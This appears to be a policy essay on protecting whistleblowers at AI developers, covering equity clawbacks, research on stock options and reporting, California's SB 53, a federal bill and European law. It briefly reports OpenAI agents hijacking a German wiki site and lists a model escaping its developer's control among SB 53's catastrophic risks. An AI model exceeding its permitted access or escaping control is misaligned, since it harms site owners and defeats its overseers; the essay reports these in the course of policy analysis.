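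A company also can't leave every employee to decide what is safe to release. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees badly misjudged this, four people could each cause a serious leak, however careful the rest were. Nolan reproduces a comment on the dismissals by Charlie Bullock, of the legal policy organisation LawAI, who wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and that there probably should not be one. Bullock withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

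The weakness in this case is that the company usually decides what must stay secret. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, and that the company reportedly knew for months but disclosed it only after independent researchers made it public. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for reporting such incidents. Evaluators with proper access could reduce the problem, because they can examine sensitive records without publishing them. According to the three researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company, which is another way to protect secrets without hiding a hazard.

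None of these reasons justifies a ban on criticism that reveals nothing confidential. A company could argue that the public gives a former insider's opinion extra weight, and that it may be unable to respond without disclosing its own secrets. It may also want to settle a bitter personal dispute by having both sides agree to stop talking about each other. These are reasonable grounds for a narrow agreement with a particular person, but not for requiring an engineer who works on electricity grids to promise, before starting the job, never to criticise Google again.

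## Studies of pay, job loss and whistleblowing

The disputes at AI developers involve too few people to show how often equity keeps staff quiet. Researchers in accounting and economics have studied larger groups, mainly companies accused of fraud and workers who could complain to a regulator about working conditions. Several of these studies test whether company stock or the cost of losing a job affects what people report, though none covers AI developers or tests a clawback.

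### Stock options at companies accused of fraud

A company that falsifies its accounts has a motive to give stock options to its ordinary staff. The false figures usually inflate the share price and the value of the options, so an employee who exposes the fraud also reduces their own pay. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal looked for signs that companies act on this motive.

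They started with 784 lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, in which shareholders accused 663 American firms of misreporting their finances. The comparison group was every other company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had faced no such accusation, according to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches. The researchers also compared the accused firms' grants during the alleged misreporting with their grants in other years. Finally, they compared the firms that an employee had exposed with those that no employee had. Posner gives the averages in a summary of the study:

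| Firms and period | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a percentage of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused firms, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17 |
| Accused firms, during it | 2.49 |
| Accused firms, after it became public | 1.67 |
| Firms with no accusation | 1.62 |
| Accused firms that an employee exposed, during it | 1.37 |
| Accused firms that no employee exposed, during it | 2.44 |

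The last two figures are both below 2.49, so they must come from a slightly different sample or calculation. They give the study's most striking result, that firms with no whistleblower granted 78 per cent more options than firms with one.

Another widely reported figure is less clear. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, states that firms accused of misreporting granted 14 per cent more options during the alleged misreporting than firms that nobody had accused. Judging by the averages, the accused firms granted about 54 per cent more. The 14 per cent is close to the accused firms' own increase, from 2.17 to 2.49, but it could also be an estimate that adjusts for other differences between firms.

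All of these results are correlations. The accused firms may have been younger or faster-growing than the others, and such firms often pay more in options. Comparing each firm with itself in other years removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, but not the temporary effects of the fraud. While false accounts inflate the share price, employees may be keen to receive options, and the company can save cash by granting them. After the fraud comes to light and the price falls, options are less attractive. Grants could therefore rise and fall with the fraud even if no manager had thought about whistleblowers.

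The comparison between firms with and without a whistleblower also depends on a small group. Morris reports that whistleblowers targeted only about 10 per cent of the companies, which would be roughly 66 firms. Every accused firm had been caught. If options silenced a company's staff so well that its fraud never came to light, that company could be in the comparison group, and the study would understate the effect.

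In a discussion published in the same issue of the journal, Sloan (2016) found the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". He called for further research to rule out other explanations and to understand employees' motives. Call and colleagues had already acknowledged, in a passage Posner quotes, that the evidence was "circumstantial" because they could not observe why employees had reported or kept quiet. Columbia's press release quotes Rajgopal as saying that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing, which the study's data cannot establish.

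A later study gives the theory some indirect support. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), by the accounting researchers Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, reports that companies manipulated earnings more as they gave ordinary staff more stock options. They did so through real business decisions that ordinary employees help to carry out, such as overproducing goods or giving customers overly generous credit. The link was weaker at companies with more independent boards. But this is another correlation, and the study did not measure whether anyone spoke up.

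The fraud results apply best to an AI developer that misleads investors or customers about its test results. As in accounting fraud, its share price would depend partly on a false statement, and an employee with equity would lose money when the truth came out. The results apply less well to a researcher who thinks the next model may be uncontrollable, because the company may have told no lies and investors may already know that some staff are worried.

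Equity could still affect how serious the hazard seems to such a researcher. Two honest researchers can look at the same test results and disagree about what a future model will do, whereas an accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that something is wrong. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, cites earlier research finding that people who benefit from an immoral act judge it more leniently. If people also judge risks more leniently when they benefit from them, a researcher with $3 million of stock might sincerely conclude that there is nothing to report.

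### Experiments on stock that employees cannot sell

An experiment can avoid the problem of differences between companies because the researchers assign each participant a kind of pay. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock, which the holder cannot yet sell, with stock that the holder can sell at any time, and varied whether a whistleblower could receive a large reward. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report than unrestricted stock did when large rewards were available, but it could make a whistleblowing system less effective when they were not.

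In a passage that Scheetz and colleagues quote, Rose and colleagues explain that managers with unrestricted stock can sell it before anyone blows the whistle and the price falls. Managers with restricted stock have to bear the loss, so a reward may make reporting worthwhile for them. For example, if a report would reduce the value of a manager's restricted stock by $300,000, a reward of $1 million would more than cover the loss.

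Staff at private AI developers hold equity much like restricted stock, because they can usually sell it only when the company arranges a sale. The large rewards that Rose and colleagues had in mind come from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, under which the SEC, the securities regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects for breaches of securities law. An employee who reports an AI hazard that involves no such breach gets no reward under the Act. That employee's position is closest to the experiment's combination of restricted stock and no reward, which was the least favourable for disclosure.

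Scheetz and colleagues tested stock options in more detail. They recruited 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received options at work. Participants read about a department manager who discovers a superior repeatedly recording expenses as assets, which makes the company look more profitable. Options made up about 80 per cent of the department manager's yearly pay. For some participants, the first quarter of the options would vest the next day, and for others in four years. The shares were worth $30. In some versions the options let the manager buy them for $20, which made the options valuable, and in others for $40, which made them worthless for the time being.

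Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The average rating was highest, at 6.04, when the options were valuable and about to vest, and was 5.80 when they were worthless and years from vesting. The study's other averages imply ratings of about 5.4 or 5.5 for the remaining two combinations. The largest difference was only about 0.6 of a point, or roughly a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary).

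The participants whose options were most valuable and about to vest were the most willing to report, which is the opposite of what the silencing theory predicts. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that these people had something to lose and wanted to stop the damage quickly. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65 per cent said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud. Most knew that this would be insider trading, but those who intended to sell were no more or less likely to report the fraud than the others.

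The researchers also questioned 216 salaried employees as a comparison group. This group averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan over Call and colleagues. The support is weak because 57 per cent of the comparison group had also held stock options at some time. The anonymous hotline removed much of the risk of retaliation, and nobody stood to lose money on the imaginary $20 options. Most people in every group said they would probably report, but it is easier to say so in a survey than to report at work.

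Whether the employer is listed on a stock exchange may also matter. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* found in an experiment that a longer vesting period for restricted stock made people more willing to report wrongdoing at public companies but less willing at private ones. If this holds for AI developers, long vesting periods would discourage disclosure at a private company such as OpenAI but encourage it at a listed one such as Google. However, these participants were also considering financial wrongdoing, not a dangerous model.

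### The case that equity encourages early warnings

Companies often defend equity pay by arguing that people who own part of a business care about its future. By this argument, employees who cannot sell their shares for years should want to stop a hazard early, before it causes a disaster that destroys the shares' value. The restriction on sales, which makes private stock resemble scrip, would then also make employees more careful.

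The strength of this incentive depends on how much a warning costs shareholders. University of Georgia researchers and their colleagues examined 81 companies that whistleblowers had accused in the press of financial misconduct. Over the five days around the reports, the accused companies' shares did 2.84 per cent worse than those of other firms. For companies accused of manipulating their earnings, the difference was 7.3 per cent. On $3 million of stock, those differences amount to about $85,000 and $219,000.

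Suppose a researcher's warning would cost them $219,000 in this way, and that the hazard, if nobody dealt with it, would eventually halve the value of their stock, a loss of $1.5 million. Speaking up makes financial sense if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of preventing that loss. But if the researcher expects to sell half of the shares before the disaster, only $750,000 is at stake, and the warning needs a 29 per cent chance of success. The financial case for speaking up is therefore strongest for people who will hold their stock for a long time. This calculation leaves out retaliation, which could easily cost the researcher more than the $219,000.

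Employees have other reasons to prevent a company from collapsing. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* (2019) combined American census data with the SEC's enforcement cases. Employees of firms that had committed fraud lost a total of about 50 per cent of a year's wages compared with similar workers elsewhere, and were much more likely to leave or lose their jobs after the fraud ended. But these firms were hiring during the fraud, so an employee might see a growing company and no reason to interfere until it was too late.

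*Keeping them honest?* (Birkhead, 2024) offers the best evidence that shared ownership can improve honesty. In a sample of large and medium-sized American companies from 2008 to 2019, managers manipulated earnings less at firms where most employees owned stock. Birkhead argues that employees who own shares monitor one another, and that their firms share more financial information internally, which makes it harder for managers to hide the truth.

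This finding doesn't necessarily contradict that of Holderness and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Birkhead examined misleading accounting judgements, such as an overly optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills. Holderness and colleagues found their effect in real business decisions, not accounting judgements. Employee ownership could reduce misleading accounting judgements while also encouraging staff to push unnecessary sales at the end of a quarter.

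Birkhead's result may not apply to AI developers. He argues that small holdings give employees little to gain from inflating the share price, and he cites earlier estimates that ordinary employees in such schemes held about $27,000 of stock on average, while managers held about $2.2 million. Many AI researchers hold as much as those managers or far more. AI developers also tend to restrict information about their most advanced models, so their employees may be less able to monitor one another.

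Long holding periods may not make people think further ahead, either. *Unanticipated Effects of Restricted Stock on Managers' Risky Investment Decisions* (2017) describes a laboratory experiment in which long holding periods could make managers feel less connected to their future selves and then become more willing to take large risks with their firms for personal gain. The experiment concerned investment decisions, but an AI researcher who cannot sell their stock for several years might also care less about what happens to it.

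More basically, a share price reflects only the harm a company expects to pay for. If an AI system caused $10 billion of damage but the developer had to pay only $1 billion in compensation, its shareholders would have a financial reason to prevent just a tenth of the harm. Shareholders may also lose money if the company delays a model out of caution and a competitor releases one first. And equity adds almost nothing to the motive for preventing the worst disasters, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone already has a stronger reason to prevent it than the value of their shares.

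### Making it cheaper to lose a job

Unemployment benefits reduce J, the pay that a worker in the earlier model loses while out of work. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator when these benefits increased substantially. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid.

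The increase came mainly at firms where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear of dismissal had been holding complaints back. This study is better evidence of cause and effect than the option study, because a rise in state benefits is much less likely than an option grant to be part of the employer's plans.

Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied the opposite change in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* With its unemployment fund close to running out of money after the Great Recession, North Carolina cut the most that an unemployed worker could normally collect from about $14,000 to $7,000. Dahl and Knepper examined the sexual harassment charges that workers then filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. The agency tells the employer about a charge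 within ten days, so workers who file can seldom remain anonymous.

Researchers cannot count the charges that frightened workers never file, so Dahl and Knepper examined whether the charges that were filed had merit. If speaking becomes riskier, people with less serious or less certain cases should drop out first, leaving a larger share of charges with merit. In North Carolina that share rose by 7 percentage points after the benefit cut, an increase of more than 30 per cent relative to other states. The method assumes that the harassment itself did not become more severe when benefits fell. Dahl and Knepper also found that charges were more likely to have merit when unemployment was high, which is also consistent with fear deterring weaker cases.

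In both studies, modest sums seem to have influenced whether people reported serious problems. The hypothetical researcher's $2.15 million in salary and unvested equity is about 300 times the $7,000 that North Carolina took away, but its effect on reporting would not be 300 times as large. The loss of $7,000 may frighten a worker with no savings more than the loss of $2 million would frighten a millionaire. These findings probably apply best to AI developers' contractors and junior staff, for whom a few months without pay would be a hardship.

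A worker who reports a dangerous machine or a harasser is often protecting themselves, while a researcher who reports a dangerous model is mostly protecting strangers. An inspector can examine a machine but cannot quickly confirm that a model still in training will deceive its users next year, so an employee who warns about the model may take the same risk with much less chance of being proved right.

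Forbidding retaliatory dismissal can improve safety, as can reducing what workers lose when they are dismissed. In most American jobs, the employer can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, but many states adopted an exception that forbids dismissing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that the exception substantially reduced injuries and explained 14 per cent of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. An earlier version (2022) also examined statutory protections and found that they improved safety only if employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them.

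Unlike the others, this study measures injuries as well as complaints. It cannot separate the effect of whistleblowing from that of compensation claims, which also give an employer a financial reason to prevent accidents. The researchers could count injuries because they happen every year in thousands of workplaces, whereas a rare AI disaster would leave no such record of gradual improvement.

Workers also need to believe that a complaint will lead to action. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that whistleblower tips about safety rose by about 15 per cent after regulators issued press releases. The increase was larger where employees had stronger protection, so publicity seems to encourage more reporting when workers have less to fear.

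### Paying people to report

Rewards can offset what a whistleblower expects to lose. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows of fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined court decisions that increased these rewards. People filed more lawsuits afterward, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them, which suggests that the extra cases were worth pursuing.

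The rewards may still be too small to cover well-paid people's losses. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by the same researchers, traced what happened to up to 1,168 people who had filed such lawsuits. Ordinary employees suffered the most. The expected reward was about $140,000, which is about a seventh of the $995,000 the invented AI researcher expected to lose by speaking while employed and two-fifths of the $350,000 expected loss from speaking after leaving.

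*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) tested in a laboratory whether paying people to report weakens their moral reasons for doing so. The experiment varied the rewards and whether other people could judge the whistleblower. Rewards made reporting more likely and did not greatly weaken the motives that came from the prospect of social judgement.

NC State (2015) describes an experiment in which participants who had been offered money to report a fraud became more likely to report it when the offer increased, but participants who had first considered the question without money did not. Taylor, one of the researchers, concluded that the first offer had turned an ethical choice into a financial one. A company that offers too little could therefore discourage people who would have reported for nothing. Taylor advised companies to concentrate on anti-retaliation protections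 that employees trust.

Very large rewards for whistleblowing could also lead managers to hide defects from their employees. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* explains a theoretical model by the accounting researchers Nan and Zheng, in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee who could fix it. If the reward for going to a regulator is too high, the manager expects the employee to report the defect instead of fixing it, and keeps it secret. Fewer people then know about the defect, and it may last longer.

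An AI developer might respond to large rewards by letting fewer people see its test results. But the model doesn't fit safety researchers well, because they often find the hazard themselves and then tell the manager. A company could keep them from finding hazards only by doing less testing, which customers, evaluators or regulators might notice.

Whistleblower rewards also depend on someone having broken the law. The SEC pays them out of penalties, and under the False Claims Act they come out of money the government recovers. A researcher who correctly predicts that a planned model will be dangerous and persuades the company not to build it gets no reward, because there is no penalty or recovery to pay it from.

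## Laws and contract terms that protect disclosure

Most legal protections and rewards for whistleblowers depend on someone having broken the law. Lawmakers can also void promises of silence, forbid retaliation, protect pay workers have already earned, or give workers an independent body to report to. The main laws that apply to staff at AI developers do only some of these things.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | Penalty |
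|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 (United States) | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law | The securities regulator (SEC) | Civil penalties, $18 million in one case |
| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Government, or people in the company with authority to act | Up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages |
| SB 53 (California) | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company with authority to act | The same, plus legal fees |
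| Silenced No More Act (California) | Current and departing employees | Unlawful acts at work | Anyone | The employer cannot enforce the term |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Staff, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Set by each member state |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Britain) | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety, among others | The employer, regulators and sometimes others | Compensation with no upper limit |

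### Voiding promises of silence

In 1831 Parliament voided agreements to pay wages in goods, even if the worker had consented. Britain's Employment Rights Act similarly voids any term in an agreement with an employer to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A contract that bans criticism of the employer for life therefore cannot stop a researcher in London from telling the appropriate regulator that a model endangers people's safety. The ban may still cover other criticism, such as a complaint about the company's choice of customers.

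California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using non-disparagement clauses to hide harassment, discrimination or anything else at work that an employee reasonably believes is unlawful. It protects public statements as well as official reports. Employers must also give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. OpenAI's old seven-day deadline would usually have met that requirement, although some people found it too short.

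OpenAI's clawback may have been void under ordinary contract law. A promise generally binds someone only if they get something in return, and OpenAI was offering units that former employees had already earned. The company could have replied that the employees' original contracts required them to sign a release to keep the units. A former employee would have had to guess which argument a court would accept.

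Rule 21F-17, an American securities regulation, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (FindLaw). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that the SEC can act whether or not the agreement silenced anyone. The SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required people to give up whistleblower awards.

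The rule deters companies only if they expect the SEC to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results* describes cases of this kind as "notably absent" from the agency's results for that year.

### Forbidding retaliation

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important whistleblower law for American AI staff, because most of the leading developers are based there. It forbids employers to punish employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The section's main gap, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, is that an employee who reports a serious danger gets no protection if the company has broken no law.

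SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of that gap. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how narrowly the Act defines a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also do one of the following:

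- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

A risk of 40 deaths would not count, and neither would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents.

Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report these dangers with protection. That could mean a small safety team or, on a broader reading, everyone who works on information security. Contractors have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill in September 2025, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But any employee can report a breach of SB 53 with protection. The Act forbids large developers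 to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so an engineer who knows that a company's published account of one is false can report it to the attorney general with protection.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. It would do little to deter a company that could save $2 million in unvested stock by dismissing the invented researcher. A lawsuit is a greater threat because, under the Act's text, reproduced by FindLaw, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

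The Act also lets a judge grant temporary relief, such as an order restoring the job, as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law. An appeal does not suspend the order. When deciding whether to grant relief, the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI said their dismissals had this effect.

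Such rules help because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied.

For some claims, California law now presumes that a punishment is retaliation if it comes within 90 days of the report, unless the employer can show otherwise. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Congress copy this presumption. It would not have helped the British miners who lost their jobs six months after reporting gas, and a manager today could also wait until the 90 days had passed.

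### The federal bill

Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers only in certain industries or when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to cover AI, and the Senate referred it to a committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The protections had not become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to improve and pass them. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs if it does not pass by early January 2027.

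The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone in the company with authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back, along with damages and twice their lost pay. The worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

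The bill protects a warning about a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it, which could weaken the protection considerably. Gitau and colleagues argue that a company could point to any response, however superficial, and claim that the worker had no protection. If the company had added a simple filter to a dangerous model, the researcher might have to prove in court that the filter was inadequate.

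The bill would also do little for people who are still deciding whether to speak, because it would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a whistleblower but not from asking everyone to sign one. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to ban such terms outright, as Rule 21F-17 does, and to fine companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million per violation, which is 5,000 times California's maximum fine.

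They also propose protecting workers on visas. Withdrawing a worker's visa petition in response to a disclosure would count as retaliation, and the government would let the worker stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint continued. In the earlier example, having to leave the country was as bad for the researcher as losing $1 million, so this protection could matter more than double pay.

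In October 2026, members of both parties introduced a separate consumer protection bill that would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The FTC had just opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

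Whistleblower groups warned in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that a federal law overriding state AI laws would remove protections that states had already created.

### A hazard that breaks no law

Suppose a researcher in California finds that a model can easily be manipulated into giving highly effective instructions for bombing a crowded building with ordinary explosives. The company plans to release the model anyway. It has made no public claims about this danger and isn't breaking any law. The researcher sends the test results to a private evaluator, and the company fires the researcher for it.

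Section 1102.5 does not protect the researcher, because the company has not broken the law and the evaluator is neither a government body nor part of the company. SB 53 does not help either, because the risks it lists do not include ordinary explosives. The company might sue the researcher for revealing a trade secret. Federal trade secrets law gives immunity only to people who report a suspected violation of law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer.

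Small changes to the facts would change the answer.

| Change to the example | Does California law protect the researcher? |
|---|---|
| The researcher tells the attorney general about the explosives | No, because the company has broken no law and SB 53 does not cover ordinary explosives |
| The model gives expert help with a biological weapon that could kill thousands, and the researcher tells the attorney general | Yes, if the researcher's job includes managing such risks |
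| The researcher tells only the evaluator about the biological weapon | No |
| The company has lied publicly about the biological risk, and the researcher reports the lie to the attorney general | Yes, whatever the researcher's job |

The federal bill would protect a report about the explosives to a regulator or a member of Congress, but not to the evaluator.

A researcher in London would have a better case. British law covers disclosures about dangers to health and safety even if nobody is breaking the law. It can also protect a disclosure to an outsider if the worker reasonably believes the information, does not act for personal gain and behaves reasonably in the circumstances. The worker must normally have told the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. A tribunal would decide whether these conditions were met only after the disclosure,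 so the researcher could not be certain of protection when contacting the evaluator.

The EU directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring the test results might be a breach. Workers in the EU can also go public and keep their protection if the authorities do not act in time or if the workers reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

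### Should the law protect reports to private evaluators?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted, in the comment that Nolan reproduces, that California protects workers who report concerns to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought the protection probably should not extend to private safety organisations.

In its article on designing these laws, LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. It also warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or hostile governments reproduce it. LawAI suggests protecting a wide range of safety warnings. If companies fear leaks, it suggests protecting only the warnings that workers send to a secure government office or hotline. It would give outside testers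 the same right to report to the government.

Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect people who tell the public, including the press and other researchers, if earlier reports have produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if official reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. This protection would not cover classified information. They would also protect anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement, which would include many evaluators.

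Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that companies that regulate themselves reveal only what they want to. OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in September 2026 that committed developers to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", and OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and was also one of Gitau's co-authors, so the two works are not independent.

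The case for telling only the government is strongest when officials understand the warning and can act on it. LawAI doubts that California has such officials. SB 53 sends whistleblowers' reports of catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority, but the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction. The attorney general did subpoena OpenAI in autumn 2026 over cybersecurity incidents and risks. But promising whistleblowers protection does little good if the official they warn cannot stop a dangerous release. The miners at Centralia had a similar problem when they wrote to their governor.

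Congress could protect disclosures to evaluators whom the company has approved and who have agreed to keep its secrets. This would avoid most of the risk of leaks, since these evaluators already handle sensitive records. But the company would still choose who could receive a protected warning, and might prefer lenient evaluators.

Workers can also get advice without revealing secrets. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports about possible breaches of the AI Act. A researcher could use Third Opinion to find out whether a test result was alarming and the AI Office's channel to report it.

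### Paying for disclosure

The SEC pays whistleblowers whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. In fiscal year 2025 it awarded about $60 million to 48 people (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The average award of $1.25 million exceeds the $995,000 that the invented researcher expected to lose by speaking while employed. But the SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals that year, so the awards averaged about $1,100 per submission. An insider with good documents has a much better chance than the average tipster, but would still be unwise to rely on an award.

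The programme's future is also uncertain. *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reports that the SEC made no awards in the first three months of fiscal year 2026. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has argued that the programme creates "perverse incentives".

### The "Right to Warn" letter and company policies

In June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because, in a passage quoted by LawAI, "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They asked AI developers to accept four principles:

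- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public and those same bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

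The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was sceptical because the group offered few details. In the *New York Times* article about the letter, the only specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little. They might also have had no hidden hazard to reveal.

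Developers have since adopted parts of the first two principles. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which explains how staff can report problems, bans retaliation and recognises their right to go to the government. The same month, Anthropic stated in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it manages dangerous capabilities, that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses existed. Neither company promised in these documents to protect staff who publish confidential information as a last resort.

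SB 53 has since required large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks internally and anonymously. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. These requirements could prevent the company from quietly ignoring a warning, but they do not require anyone independent to judge whether its response is adequate.

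Many of the companies' commitments are still voluntary, and some members of Congress seem to want firmer assurances. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman in October 2026 to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

### Protecting equity

Existing laws and bills contain little about company stock. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. They believe a court might treat clawing back equity in this way as retaliation under the federal bill, but might also dismiss a private company's shares as too speculative to value. They propose adding one sentence to the bill explicitly defining an equity clawback as retaliation.

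Compensation for lost unvested equity is even less certain. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, in which a California court held that stock options are not wages. If a court doubled the hypothetical researcher's $150,000 in lost salary but awarded nothing for stock, the resulting $300,000 would cover 14 per cent of the $2.15 million loss. Gitau and colleagues want the law to count equity as back pay. If a court then doubled the whole loss, the researcher would receive $4.3 million.

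Companies could reduce the risk sooner by changing their contracts. They could promise never to cancel vested equity, to give critics equal access to share sales, and to let equity keep vesting while a retaliation claim is pending. The effect on the researcher's expected loss can be estimated by assuming that exclusion from sales would halve the value of the $3 million in vested shares, that the $2 million in unvested equity vests evenly over four years, and that a claim takes two years.

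| Contract terms | Speech cost while employed | Speech cost after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | $995,000 | $350,000 |
| No cancellation of vested equity | $845,000 | $200,000 |
| No cancellation, and equal access to sales | $695,000 | $50,000 |
| All three | $395,000 | $50,000 |

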